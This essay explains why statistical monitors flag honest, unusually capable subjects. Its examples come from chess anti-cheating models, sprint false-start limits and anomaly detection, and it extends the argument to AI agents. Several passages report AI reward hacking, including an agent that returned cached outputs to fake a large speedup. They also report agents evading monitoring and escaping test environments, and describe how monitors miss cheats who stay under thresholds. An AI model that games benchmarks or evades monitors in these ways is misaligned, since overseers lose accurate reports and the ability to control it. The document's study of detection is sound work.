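# When monitors mistake exceptional honest competence for misbehavior

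## Why honest excellence can look like cheating

A monitor is a person, program or AI model that reviews behavior and flags possible misconduct, such as cheating, fraud or sabotage. Many monitors look for performance that an honest subject (the person or AI system being monitored) would be unlikely to produce, without using any description of the misconduct itself. Cheats produce such performance, but so do honest subjects who are unusually good, so these monitors will flag some honest subjects too.

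In July 2023 Velpula Sarayu, a 17-year-old from India, entered an open chess tournament at Pontevedra in Spain with an official rating of 1845, the lowest of the 79 players. On the Elo scale used in chess, 1600 marks a good club player, 2200 a master and 2800 world championship standard. TarjeiJS reported in *Indian 1800-Rated 17-Year-Old Scores Sensational Result In Spain* that she faced three grandmasters and four international masters, lost only to the eventual winner and finished second. That result would be expected of a player rated 2575, and some people quietly suspected her of cheating. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo who monitors tournaments for the International Chess Federation (FIDE), responded in *Should These Quantities Be Linear?* (2023). He argued that her rating was badly out of date because the pandemic had cut off officially rated play in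 India while she kept improving, and he estimated her real strength at about 2398. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 1845 would be expected to score about four points in a hundred games against an opponent rated 2400, while a player rated 2398 would be expected to score about fifty.

Skeptics pointed out that her rating had changed ten times between December 2021 and June 2023 and had drifted slightly down. Regan replied that all those events took place in India, where her opponents' ratings were also out of date, and that a player who merely holds her own against people 400 points underrated will stay 400 points underrated. FIDE's rating page, *Velpula Sarayu*, lists her at 2050 in August 2023, 2386 in September, 2443 in October, and still 2315 in February 2025. ChessBase India later reported that she had become a Woman Grandmaster. Later results cannot prove what happened in one tournament,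 but they fit a strong player with an old rating much better than a weak player with outside help.

### How a monitor arrives at a flag

The design is an old one in computer security. In 1987 Denning described a program that would build profiles of normal logins, commands and file accesses and report departures from them. It required no information about the computer's security flaws or how an intruder might exploit them. Monitors built this way work in four steps, and Regan's chess software illustrates each one.

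The monitor starts from a baseline, an estimate of how honest subjects of a given ability perform and how much their performance normally varies. In *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation*, Regan (2024) describes a chess model trained on in-person games from 2010 to 2019 between evenly matched players, at ratings from 1025 to 2825. Given a rating and a position, the model returns a probability for every legal move. A cruder baseline is how often players choose the move that a strong chess program ranks first. In *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained*, Regan puts that share at 39% for players rated 1400, about 50% for those near 2100, and 61% for those at 2800.

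Next the monitor gives the behavior an anomaly score, which measures how unlikely the behavior is under the baseline. The most familiar kind is the z-score, the number of standard deviations between a performance and the baseline average. The standard deviation measures the ordinary size of chance variation. A hundred tosses of a fair coin give 50 heads on average with a standard deviation of 5, so 65 heads is a z-score of 3. Similarly, a chess player rated 2100 who finds the program's favorite move 65 times in 100 has a z-score of about 3. An honest player reaches a z-score of 3 about once in 740 attempts and a z-score of 4 about once in 32,000.

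The monitor then raises a flag if the score reaches a threshold. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In chess, FIDE accepts a z-score of 2.50 as significant when there is also physical or behavioral evidence, while Regan treats 5.00 as the level at which statistics alone might support a judgment.

The last step is the flag, which is a reason to look further. Regan built his quick screening test only to direct the attention of arbiters, the officials who run a tournament. Any statistical judgment has to wait for a slower test, which takes hours of computing per game and accounts for the difficulty of the positions the player faced. He reports that the slower test most often shows that the positions were more clear-cut than usual, and that the score often drops back into the normal range.

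Such a monitor can raise false alarms, by flagging honest behavior, and it can also miss misconduct. A commenter called RichT said Regan's method would do both. It would lead to accusations against "anyone who is talented and improving", he wrote, and it would miss a cheat who set the chess program to play only 300 points above his own level, then waited for his rating to catch up. Regan conceded that cheats can learn from knowing the method, and said that the aim was to make things harder for them. Raising the threshold for a flag reduces false alarms but increases misses, and lowering it does the opposite. As long as the scores of honest and dishonest players overlap, no threshold will eliminate both kinds of error.

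### What a flag is worth as evidence

A z-score describes how rare a performance is among honest subjects, but people easily mistake it for the chance that a particular subject is honest. *Doing Science Faithfully* (Regan, 2026) gives the example of a z-score of 3.54, which fair play produces about once in 5,000 performances. Calculating the odds that the player cheated requires two more quantities, so it would be wrong to conclude from the z-score alone that those odds are 5,000 to 1.

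One is the base rate, the share of cases that involve misconduct before anyone has seen a score. If cheating were impossible in some setting, then even a z-score of 4 would have to be a rare accident, as *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, another of Regan's presentations, points out. The other is the likelihood ratio: how probable the evidence is under misconduct, divided by how probable it is under honesty. Bayes' rule joins them:

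odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Regan illustrates the rule with a medical test. Suppose a test is 99.9% accurate, the disease affects 1 person in 10,000, and your result is positive. If 10,000 people take the test, the one who is ill will very probably test positive, and so will about 10 of the 9,999 who are well, because the test errs once in a thousand. Only one of those eleven positives is sick, so your chance of being ill is about 1 in 11, although most people first guess that they almost certainly have the disease. The odds form gives the same answer. The odds before the test are 1 to 9,999. A positive result has a probability of 0.999 in the sick and 0.001 in the healthy, a likelihood ratio of 999. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives roughly 1 to 10, so the patient is still probably healthy even though the result raised the odds nearly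 a thousandfold.

The same arithmetic applies to the z-score of 3.54. Regan estimates that between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 10,000 players cheat in in-person chess, against 1 in 50 to 1 in 200 online. If every cheat scored at least 3.54, an assumption that favors the monitor, the likelihood ratio would be the full 5,000. The odds that a player with such a score had cheated would then be about 1 to 2 in person, using the rate of 1 in 10,000, and about 100 to 1 online, using 1 in 50. If only half of all cheats scored that high, both odds would halve, and that fraction can't be worked out from the z-score alone.

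### Chance, a low baseline and unseen ability

An honest subject can draw a flag for three different reasons, and they call for different remedies.

The simplest reason is chance. The British league 4NCL published a season of screening results on a scale where 50 is average and each standard deviation is worth 5 points. 4NCL's *Article on Fair Play* counts 18 readings of 60 or more in a list of 1,097 names and finds no cause for worry. This is right, because the bell curve alone would produce about 25 readings that high. Chance can also give weak players high readings. Some of the high readings in the list belonged to players with poor results, and Regan mentions a 2023 screening score of 75 from a player rated in the 1400s who took only four points from nine games. The more players a monitor examines, the more high readings it will find by chance, which statisticians call the look-elsewhere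 effect.

A baseline set too low, by contrast, singles out people who are better than their records. In a rough calculation for a case like Sarayu's, the share of moves that match the program rises by about 1.6 percentage points for every 100 rating points, so an honest player of strength 2398 will beat the baseline for 1845 by eight or nine points. Over eight games, or around 240 analyzed moves, the standard deviation is a little over three points. An ordinary tournament for such a player therefore gives a z-score of about 2.6, which is above the level that FIDE takes seriously alongside other evidence. (This estimate treats moves as independent and positions as equally hard, and Regan's full test corrects for both.) Collecting more games makes the problem worse, because the standard deviation shrinks while the error in the baseline stays the same. With four times as many moves, the same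 honest player would have a z-score above 5.

A few such players can account for most of a monitor's false alarms. Suppose the threshold is 3.54 and 1 in 100 of 100,000 honest players is this underrated. The 99,000 accurately rated players produce about 20 false alarms, and the 1,000 underrated players produce about 170. The underrated 1% therefore receive nearly nine in ten false alarms, and the likelihood ratio for a flag drops from 5,000 to around 500. The 1 in 100 figure is an assumption, and it is probably too low for young players since the pandemic. In *Interview with Ken Regan* (Krunic, 2024), Regan describes young players who improved by 500 to 1,000 points while their published ratings did not change. At an open tournament in Astana in July 2023, he judged 63 of the 108 players to be stronger than their official ratings.

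Smaller gaps between rating and strength matter too. Annie Wang won the US Junior Women's Championship in 2021 with a FIDE rating frozen at 2384 since April 2020. Regan, who was sending the chief arbiter daily reports, estimated her rating at 2482 and wrote in *Pandemic Lag* (2021) that the official rating would have biased those reports toward false positives. He now adjusts young players' ratings upward before he scores them.

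A baseline can also be too low because the task was easier than the monitor assumed. Regan gave an example from his own youth in reply to RichT. His games tied for the third-highest rate of agreement with the computer across all the Lone Pine tournaments, a famous American series of the 1970s. But the positions were so forcing that his model predicts nearly as much agreement from any player rated 2400. Regan adds that his formal reports allow some slack for improving players and use the rating a player holds after a big result. That answers much of the objection, but it does not help a player whose rating is still catching up after the event.

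The remaining reason is real ability beyond anything the monitor has seen. There may be no better record to compare it with, because nobody comparable has come before. Chess.com banned Alireza Firouzja for cheating when he was 11, then checked by hand and found that the account belonged to an extraordinarily talented child, according to Chessdom's *Alireza Firouzja was banned for cheating on Chess.com #TweetOftheDay*. He went on to become the youngest player ever to pass 2800. Some fans wondered how many other gifted children the site had banned and discouraged. We can't tell from this story, which came out only because Firouzja became famous and could joke about the ban with a Chess.com executive.

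Only two of the three reasons, a low baseline and unseen ability, are specific to competence. They are also the hardest to tell apart from misconduct, because a prodigy and a successful cheat would both show a sudden rise. When the American grandmaster Hans Niemann was accused of cheating in 2022, NPR (2022) quoted a chess analyst who called the rise in Niemann's rating since early 2021 "almost unprecedented". The rise might also have meant that the rating system had underrated him. The commentator Maurice Ashley worried that people could now suspect any young player who improves fast. Regan thinks a gap in knowledge lay behind the dispute. There were no comprehensive studies of how quickly young players normally improve, so nobody had a good baseline for judging Niemann's rise.

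### The same problem with AI systems

AI systems' abilities change from one release to the next, sometimes by a lot. A developer who uses last year's model as the baseline is like a chess arbiter judging a player by an outdated rating. A new model that solves tasks its predecessor always failed will get a high anomaly score even if it did all the work honestly, and there may be no earlier system of similar ability to compare it with.

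Suspicion is still reasonable, because AI agents do engage in reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *CheatBench* that agents in recent incidents and controlled evaluations have accessed unauthorized information, tried to evade monitoring and broken out of restricted test environments. Their benchmark pairs difficult assignments with opportunities to cheat, since cheating is most tempting on hard tasks. Hard tasks are also where a more capable model would first show honest gains. Given these incidents, it would be rash to assume that AI agents cheat as rarely as in-person chess players do.

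Detectors of reward hacking also raise false alarms. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for measuring this behavior, compares several detection methods and reviews every flagged case by hand. One method flags programs that pass the tests the model could see but fail hidden ones. Some of the flagged programs were honest attempts that missed an unusual case or ran too slowly. Because these false alarms involved honest but flawed work, they are not evidence that such detectors flag the most capable systems in particular.

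## Choosing what to score: rarity, signs of misconduct or a broken limit

The z-scores in the chess examples measure only rarity among honest players. A monitor can instead compare how well honesty and misconduct each explain the behavior, which requires some idea of what the misconduct looks like. It can also check a performance against a limit that no honest subject should be able to beat, as sprint officials do with reaction times. The choice of score matters a good deal to exceptional honest subjects, and changing the threshold can't fix a score that measures the wrong thing.

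### Rare events under honesty and under misconduct

Anyone who tosses a fair coin 20 times will get a sequence of heads and tails that had about a one-in-a-million chance of occurring. A jumbled sequence is no reason to suspect the coin, because a loaded coin would be about as unlikely to produce it.

Suppose a coding agent solves a problem by a method that 1 in 10,000 honest agents would use. A monitor that scores rarity might well flag it, because its z-score is about 3.7. But if 1 in 10,000 cheating agents would use the method too, the likelihood ratio is 0.0001/0.0001 = 1, so the method is not evidence of cheating, however rare it is. If the odds of cheating were 1 to 99 before anyone saw the method, they are still 1 to 99 afterwards.

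A well-known example of a rare and honest move comes from the board game Go. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a five-game match against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, higher than professionals would normally play in that position. Commentators called the move strange, and one said he had thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo's network for predicting human moves estimated that a human would play it about once in 10,000 times. AlphaGo won that game and took the match by four games to one, and professionals came to admire the move.

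A monitor with a baseline of human games would have given move 37 an extreme score. The score would have correctly reflected how rarely humans play the move, but it would not have helped decide whether the move was good, since plenty of terrible moves are just as rare. Now suppose a human had played it in a tournament and somebody suspected outside help. If the Go programs available to a cheat would choose the move half the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 divided by 0.0001, or 5,000. If those programs would choose it as rarely as people do, the ratio is 1. A rarity score would be the same in both cases because it doesn't account for how often cheats would play the move.

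Rarity is still a good reason to investigate. It can expose a method of cheating that nobody anticipated, and investigators with limited time may as well start with the strangest cases. But it is a poor basis for a verdict, because it doesn't distinguish a new kind of skill from a new kind of fraud.

### What the likelihood ratio requires

In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that the likelihood ratio is the best possible score in a precise sense. Write p₀(x) for the probability that an honest subject produces the evidence x, and p₁(x) for the probability that a dishonest one does. Decide what share of honest subjects the monitor may flag. Among all rules that stay within that allowance, none catches more misconduct than this one:

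flag x when p₁(x) / p₀(x) is greater than k

where k is the value that just uses up the allowance. (If many cases have a ratio of exactly k, the monitor flags a random portion of them.) Statisticians call this result the Neyman-Pearson lemma.

An invented example shows how much the choice of score can matter. Suppose a monitor of coding agents sorts their work into the groups below.

| What the monitor observes | Probability if honest | Probability if cheating | Likelihood ratio |
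|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar method, ordinary speed | 97% | 39% | 0.4 |
| Unfamiliar method, ordinary speed | 1% | 1% | 1 |
| Familiar method, sudden large speedup | 2% | 60% | 30 |

Suppose also that the monitor may flag at most 2% of honest work. If it flags the rarest work first, it uses half the allowance on unfamiliar methods, which catches 1% of the cheats. It can then flag half of the sudden speedups, which catches another 30%. If it flags by likelihood ratio, it uses the whole allowance on sudden speedups and catches 60%. It also doesn't flag the honest agents who use unfamiliar methods. The proof of the lemma is similar. Each flag uses part of a fixed allowance and adds some detection, and the likelihood ratio is the detection added per unit of allowance, so the best plan is to flag the work with the highest ratios first.

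The lemma assumes that both probabilities are known. The probability under misconduct is usually harder to estimate than the honest baseline, because confirmed cases are few, the cheats who get caught may be the clumsy ones, and cheats change their methods. When misconduct can take several forms, the best rule for detecting one form may be poor at detecting another, and often no single rule is best for all of them.

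The same chess games can count for or against a player depending on which kind of cheating the monitor tests for. Suppose a player rated 2100 would normally match a strong program's first choice on about half his moves, but matches it on 55% of 240 moves. A cheat who always copied the program's first choice would have matched all 240, so the likelihood ratio for that kind of cheating against honest play is zero. A cheat who played only 300 rating points above his own level would be expected to match about 55%, so for that kind the ratio is about 3, if we treat the moves as independent.

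### Why a perfect baseline is not enough

Even a very good baseline does not remove the need for a model of misconduct. Many machine-learning detectors rely on a baseline alone. They learn the probability density of normal data, which is the amount of probability packed into each small region, and treat anything in a low-density region as an anomaly. These detectors have often performed poorly. For instance, models trained on one standard collection of images failed to pick out images from a quite different collection as unusual. Other researchers had attributed this to inaccurate density estimates, among other causes, but *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) showed that the problem would remain even if the estimates were perfect.

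The reason is that a density depends on which quantity is recorded. Suppose honest agents take between 1 and 10 minutes over a task, and every time in that range is equally likely. The density is 1/9 per minute throughout, so no time looks more anomalous than any other. Now record the same runs as speeds, in tasks per minute. The runs that took 1 to 2 minutes cover speeds from 0.5 to 1, while those that took 9 to 10 minutes all fall between 0.10 and 0.11. The density at the fastest speed is a hundredth of the density at the slowest, so a monitor that flags low density will flag the fastest agents. If it recorded the square of the time for the same runs, it would flag the slowest.

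In general, if z = f(x) is a reversible change of units, the new density is

p(z) = p(x) / |f′(x)|

where f′(x) measures how far the change stretches the scale at that point. Le Lan and Dinh used this formula to prove much stronger results. Under weak conditions, one reversible change of description gives every point the same density, which leaves a density monitor nothing to work with. Others can give the points almost any densities one likes. With two or more measurements, it is even possible to swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly while the overall distribution stays the same. They also constructed an image in which a viewer would pick out the white pixels as the odd ones, whereas a detector with perfect knowledge of the density would pick out a particular dark gray.

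Dividing one density by another removes the dependence on units, because a change of units multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. But choosing the second density requires a guess about how anomalies behave, which is the model of misconduct that the Neyman-Pearson lemma requires. Le Lan and Dinh also cite a related proof that no test can separate anomalies from normal data better than chance without assumptions about the anomalies.

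The argument about units applies to continuous quantities such as times, not to the probabilities of individual moves in Regan's chess model. But anyone using that model still has to decide what to count. The exact sequence of moves in a long game is extremely improbable for every player, honest or not. The share of moves that match a chess program's is useful because cheaters use chess programs, so a score based on it already depends on an assumption about how people cheat.

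### When honest and dishonest behavior are identical

Sometimes a model of misconduct doesn't help either, because misconduct and honest work would produce the same behavior. Canale and Soulis (2026) demonstrated this on a Windows computer in *Detecting Shadow AI*, where they wanted to find AI agents that employees run without their IT department's approval. Such an agent typically keeps a connection open to a remote AI model and runs commands on the machine, so an obvious rule is to flag any program that does both.

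However, for any such agent, one can write what Canale and Soulis call a behavioral twin, which is the same program connected to a service unrelated to AI. One of their test agents was a Python script that contacted Anthropic's AI service and ran commands. Its twin behaved the same way but contacted a public index of Python software. A detector that uses only behavior must classify both programs the same way, so it will either flag the harmless twin or miss the agent.

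Canale and Soulis tried two behavioral rules on 12 agents and 9 harmless programs. One rule caught 9 of the agents and the other caught 10. Each also flagged four harmless programs: all three twins and a routine command developers use to install software. Their own detector also checks which service a program is contacting, and it flagged every agent in most of its five runs and none of the harmless programs. They acknowledge that the comparison favors their detector, because they had corrected it using some of the same cases and scanned each agent soon after it started. In a separate test, the detector missed an agent that reached its AI model through an unlisted intermediary, but both behavioral rules flagged the agent.

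Whether two programs look identical depends on what the monitor records. Canale and Soulis note that finer measurements, such as the delay between a model's reply and the next command, might separate real agents from ordinary automation. In chess, an honest player who is 300 points underrated and a cheat who plays 300 points above his own level could choose their moves in exactly the same way. The likelihood ratio between those two explanations, based on the moves alone, would then stay at 1 however many games the monitor collects. Only other evidence can separate them, such as a hidden phone or the player's results in a room where no help is available.

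### The 0.100-second rule in sprinting

Scoring results against a limit on what is possible seems to avoid these difficulties. If no honest subject can pass the limit, the probability of passing it honestly is zero and the likelihood ratio is infinite. The monitor needs no detailed model of misconduct, because any misconduct that could produce the result explains it better than honesty does. This argument holds only if the probability is exactly zero.

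Sprinting has had such a limit since the 1990s. Sensors in the starting blocks measure how soon after the gun each runner reacts, and officials treat a time under 0.100 seconds as a sign of a false start. The Independent explains that science suggests the human body cannot react any faster, so a quicker runner must have anticipated the gun.

Shortly before the 2022 World Championships in Eugene, Oregon, the American hurdler Devon Allen ran the 110-meter hurdles within 0.04 seconds of the world record. At the championships, the system recorded his reaction times as 0.123 seconds in his heat, 0.101 in the semifinal and 0.099 in the final. Officials disqualified him for reacting a thousandth of a second too quickly and did not let him run under protest, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Eagles’ Devon Allen disqualified from 110 meter hurdles* (2022).

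The evidence for the limit is weaker than its precision suggests. *On Devon Allen's Disqualification at the 2022 World Track and Field Championships* (Fiore, Schifano and Yan, 2025) traces the limit partly to limited data on Finnish national-level athletes, who may not represent the best sprinters. It cites controlled experiments from 2007 and 2009 which found that reactions under 0.1 seconds are physiologically plausible. Studies of race results have often concluded the opposite and recommended raising the limit. But athletes in races know that starting too quickly can disqualify them, and an earlier study found that sprinters reacted faster when the false-start rules were more lenient. The rule therefore affects the data that people use to judge it. Other monitors that punish extreme performance may have the same problem, since honest subjects learn to hold back and the records then seem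 to confirm the limit.

Fiore and colleagues also modeled men's reaction times in the semifinals and finals of the 100 meters and 110-meter hurdles at World Championships from 1999 to 2023, allowing for differences between venues and races. If nobody deliberately jumps the gun, the model predicts a time under 0.10 seconds in about 1 start in 362, under 0.09 in about 1 in 2,000, and under 0.08 in about 1 in 14,600. Without the 2022 data, the first figure becomes 1 in 515. Each event has 24 semifinalists and 8 finalists, so a championship has 64 such starts, and about one honest start by a man should break the 0.10-second limit every six to eight championships. For women, the model predicts a time under 0.10 seconds in about 1 start in 1,800.

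These figures are uncertain. The data include some disqualified runners, who may have been guessing, which would make fast honest reactions seem more common than they are. Athletes who hold back would have the opposite effect.

Even so, the estimates are good enough to show that a single cutoff treats very different evidence alike, such as readings of 0.099 and 0.050 seconds. Suppose that a runner who guesses is equally likely to start at any moment within 0.1 seconds of the gun, before or after. The chance that the guess lands between 0.09 and 0.10 seconds after the gun is 5%, against about 0.23% for an honest runner in the model, so the likelihood ratio is about 22. For a start after the gun but under 0.08 seconds, the ratio is nearly 6,000. If 1% of runners guess, a reading between 0.09 and 0.10 is still more likely to come from an honest start. The assumptions about guessing are invented,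 but interpreting a reading just under the limit requires some assumptions of this kind.

### A limit also depends on the measuring equipment

There was also reason to doubt the readings in Eugene. Johnson (2022), in *Devon Allen DQ Update*, argued that the reaction times at that championship were drastically different. Men in the two short sprint events recorded 25 reaction times under 0.115 seconds, compared with 3 at the 2019 championships.

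Fiore and colleagues tested the suspicion by comparing athletes with themselves, so that a faster group of runners could not explain the difference. They compared reaction times at the 2022 World Championships in Eugene with the same athletes' times at national meets earlier that year and at the 2019 and 2023 World Championships, treating men and women separately. In all six comparisons, the athletes reacted significantly faster in Eugene. Four leading American hurdlers had run at the national championships in the same stadium a few weeks earlier, and all four reacted faster in every race at the World Championships. The study does not establish that the equipment was faulty, but a shift of two thousandths of a second would have been enough to put Allen below the limit.

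Such shifts are quite possible. Fiore and colleagues report that simple force sensors can register a start up to 0.026 seconds later than more sophisticated methods. Researchers at the University of Michigan attribute an apparent improvement in women's Olympic reaction times to changes in the timing company's algorithm, and consider better training an unlikely cause. They add that if the system applied men's force thresholds to women, a woman who knew this could start up to 0.020 seconds early without being caught. Measurement errors can therefore cause misses as well as false alarms.

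After Allen's disqualification, World Athletics Council member Antti Pihlakoski asked for a study of the Eugene championships and for rule changes, Revista Atletismo reported. For the 2023 championships, referees could let an athlete whose time was just under the limit run under protest, according to the blog the5krunner (2023).

Scottish Athletics' *Key Rules and Regulations* (2026), which reproduces the British rules for 2026 to 2028, still sets the limit at 0.100 seconds. A faster reaction sets off a sound in the starter's headphones to signal a "possible false start". The starter calls the runners back and examines the reaction times and other information from the system, which officials are to use as a resource in reaching a correct decision. This wording makes the reading a reason to investigate, but the rule on protests comes closer to making it decisive. An athlete whom a certified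 system has caught may not run under protest unless the referee finds the system's information obviously inaccurate. An athlete who wins an appeal afterwards should get a chance to run alone and record a time. World Athletics' *Innovation, research and development* lists false-start rules among the subjects for further study.

### Speed limits for computer code

Computer chips allow firmer limits than human bodies do, because engineers know how fast a chip can calculate and how fast it can move data. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, computed such limits for 235 programming problems on one of NVIDIA's GPUs, the chips that run most large AI models. They call them speed-of-light bounds. The basic calculation is

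shortest possible time = the larger of (operations ÷ peak operations per second) and (bytes moved ÷ peak bytes per second)

Suppose a task needs 10 trillion operations and has to move 8 billion bytes, on a chip that can perform 1,000 trillion operations and move 8 trillion bytes per second. The arithmetic takes at least 10 milliseconds, and moving the data takes at least 1 millisecond. Even if the two overlap perfectly, the task takes at least 10 milliseconds. A program that reports an answer after 2 milliseconds has not done the work as specified.

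Monitors have good reason to check for reward hacking. Lin and colleagues had an AI agent optimize code for every problem, and they flagged 14.5% of its submissions for reward hacking. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one such hack. Agents were speeding up part of a large language model, and some early runs reported that the new code was more than 1,000 times faster than the reference program. Suspicion of that figure would have been justified. The benchmark timed the code repeatedly on inputs stored at the same memory addresses, and an agent had written code that saved its output the first time and returned the saved copy afterwards. The output was correct, so it passed every check, but the code had stopped doing the calculation. The best legitimate code for the same task was about 93 times faster than the reference.

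Yet Luo and colleagues also report a speedup of 1,101 times on another task and present it as genuine. The task was to score the tokens in a text (the small pieces that a language model processes) and return the 2,048 with the highest scores. If a text has no more than 2,048 tokens, the answer is all of them, so none need scoring. The agents' code used this shortcut, which applied to 69 of the 128 test inputs, while the reference program did the full calculation. A monitor that flagged every speedup above 1,000 times would have caught both the saved outputs and this legitimate shortcut.

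A hardware limit would not necessarily have done better. Lin and colleagues derive their bounds by counting operations and bytes in reference programs. If a monitor counted all the scoring in this task's reference program, it could wrongly flag the shortcut as impossible when the code had found a way to do less work. The chip's speed is well known, but the least work a task requires may not be, and an unusually able programmer finds ways to do less. The limit can also miss cheating. On a very small task, starting the program may take longer than the arithmetic, so code that returns a saved answer could stay within the limit.

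Checking how the code saved time is more informative. Code that looks up its answers by memory address is direct evidence of the hack, since honest code for this task would have little reason to do it. Changing the data between runs would also test for the hack, because the code would then have to recalculate or return wrong answers. Luo and colleagues banned saving outputs in this way, along with other shortcuts specific to the test. If an agent believed that a saved result would be legitimate in real use, it had to report the speed with and without the saved result.

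They did not review the agents' code by hand, so the case for the 1,101-fold speedup depends on those rules, the benchmark's correctness checks and the explanation of where the time went. The speedup is measured against the reference program, which makes it look more extraordinary than it is. FlashInfer, an existing library of optimized GPU code, was already 52 times faster than the reference program on this task, and the new code was about 21 times faster than FlashInfer.

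## Estimating what an honest performer of this ability would do

Rarity scores and likelihood ratios both require the probability that an honest subject would produce the evidence. That probability depends on the subject's ability and the task's difficulty, and a monitor usually has to estimate both. Regan's chess model is a useful case study because its formulas are public and the pandemic tested them severely.

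### A probability for every legal move

*Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) sets out the original version of the model. A strong chess program gives each reasonable move in a position a value in pawns, and the model calculates the gap between each move and the best one. The wider the gaps, the more likely a human is to find the best move. If five moves are almost equally good and the rest are much worse, each of the five should have about a 20% chance of being played.

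Regan and Haworth found in more than 150,000 games that players make larger errors when one side is ahead, so the model first shrinks the gaps in value in lopsided positions. For a player who is one pawn ahead, a small difference in value counts about half as much as in an even position.

The model describes a player's skill with two numbers. The first, s, stands for sensitivity, and a lower s means that the player notices smaller differences between moves. The second, c, stands for consistency, and a higher c means that the player more reliably avoids clearly inferior moves. (Later versions add a third number related to depth of thinking.) For a move with an adjusted gap of δ, the formula is

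p(move) = p(best)^E, where E = exp((δ/s)^c)

The computer finds the p(best) that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose two players, both with c = 0.5, face a position with three plausible moves. The stronger has s = 0.10 and the weaker has s = 0.16, values in the range that Regan and Haworth fitted to real players.

| Move | Gap in pawns | Stronger player | Weaker player |
|---|---|---|---|
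| Best | 0 | 65% | 60% |
| Second | 0.10 | 31% | 32% |
| Third | 0.40 | 4% | 8% |

If the only alternative to the best move were 1.60 pawns worse, the stronger player would find the best move 95% of the time and the weaker player 91%. Both would usually match the program in such a position, so a match there is equally weak evidence of skill and of cheating.

Regan fits s and c to games between players of nearly equal rating, at many points on the rating scale, so that any rating yields a pair of values. Regan stresses that the model uses no other information about chess. In its standard form, it also uses no information about the player except the rating, so an error in the rating causes an error in the baseline.

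### From probabilities to a z-score

The probability of the best move in each position is also the probability that the player will match the program there. Adding these probabilities over all the positions gives the expected number of matches. Regan compares the process to rolling a 1,000-sided die for each position, with each move painted on a share of the sides equal to its probability. The z-score is

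z = (actual matches − expected matches) / √(sum of p × (1 − p))

Suppose a player faces 60 easy positions with a 95% chance of a match and 180 harder ones with a 45% chance. The expected number of matches is 57 + 81 = 138, and the standard deviation is about 6.9. A player who matches 150 times has a z-score of about 1.7. Regan calculates similar scores for the average size of a player's errors, and for the number of matches when any move tied for best counts as a match.

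Memorized opening moves have to be removed before the calculation, because a club player can reproduce a dozen excellent moves from memory. Regan excludes the first eight turns of every game, along with any later opening moves that players rated 2300 or above had already played in a large database. He reports that removing known openings has changed the scores less than the resulting loss of data has, since a smaller sample lowers z-scores. The exclusion does not cover private preparation, which matters most among the very top players.

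The formula also treats each move as a separate decision, but players carry out plans over several moves. A player who has seen a five-move combination may match the program five times because of one good idea. Regan therefore treats the sample as smaller than the number of moves. If 240 moves carried only as much information as 180 independent ones, for instance, the standard deviation would grow by about 15%, and a z-score of 3 would fall to 2.6.

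Regan checks the corrected scores by resampling real games. His early tests put together tens of thousands of simulated nine-game performances, and later ones ran millions of trials with artificial players he calls "Frankenstein Players". He reports that these players' scores follow the bell curve at every rating level, as they should if the model is right.

This validation is useful, but it tests the model on games from years when ratings were reasonably accurate. It cannot show that a particular player's rating is wrong.

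The model also has a known bias in the other direction. It was trained on games between evenly matched players, and games between unequal players tend to be messier. In tournaments where everyone plays everyone, it therefore rates the field's play 15 to 25 points below the players' average rating. Regan accepts this bias because it makes false alarms less likely, though it must also make misses slightly more likely.

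### The 2006 accusation against Vladimir Kramnik

Regan began this work because of an accusation that ignored the difficulty of the positions. In 2006 Vladimir Kramnik and Veselin Topalov were playing for the world championship, and Topalov's side was already suspicious of Kramnik's visits to the bathroom. On October 4, Topalov's manager, Silvio Danailov, published figures on how often Kramnik's moves matched the first choice of the chess program Fritz 9. He counted 40 matches in the 46 moves after the opening of the second game, or 87%, and a rate of 78% over five games. ChessBase's *Silvio Danailov accuses Kramnik of using Fritz 9* (2006) reproduces his letter.

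The letter was careless. It listed 46 moves after the opening for a game that had only 28, and its own figures added up to 76.7%. But the high match rate in the second game was real. *Testing Team Topalov's Claims of Cheating at Chess*, the page where Regan published his results, gives 85% for the same 46 moves. It also reports that 25 of them were basically forced, meaning any other move would have been much worse. Among the other 21, the matches looked random.

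A rough calculation shows how much forced moves matter. By Regan's recent figures, a player rated 2800 matches a strong program's moves 61% of the time. At that rate, an honest player would match at least 39 of 46 moves, as Kramnik did, in about one game in 2,000 (a z-score of about 3.3). But Regan suggests that about 20% of positions have an obvious best move, and in this game 25 of the 46 did. If Kramnik matched on all 25, he matched on 14 of the other 21. Elite players match slightly more than half the time when the move isn't forced, so an honest one would do at least that well in about one game in ten.

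Jason Buczyna analyzed the game with a second program, Rybka, and found that Kramnik had matched it on 30 of his last 32 moves, including 16 in a row. In their emails (Buczyna and Regan, 2006), Regan replied that about two-thirds of those 32 moves were basically forced. He proposed turning the gaps in evaluation between moves into probabilities, an early form of the idea behind the model. He guessed that strong grandmasters would prefer the better of two moves about 68% of the time when the gap was between 0.20 and 0.30 pawns. One of Kramnik's matches had a gap of 0.29, so Regan called it a 70% choice. Several others were ties, where Rybka happened to list Kramnik's move first.

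Regan (2006) also checked the accuser's side and found that Topalov matched Fritz more often than Kramnik did in the third game. One way of counting gave Topalov the same 24 matches in 28 moves that Danailov's letter apparently attributed to Kramnik. A fairer weighting put both players' match rates between 45% and 50%.

Regan found "no determinative statistical evidence" of cheating and said that this did not prove its absence. ChessBase (2022) later went further and wrote that he had debunked the accusation. Regan had sorted the moves into forced and unforced after seeing the game, which leaves room for judgment. The later model leaves less room because it uses the same formula to give every position a probability.

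### How much difficulty can change the baseline

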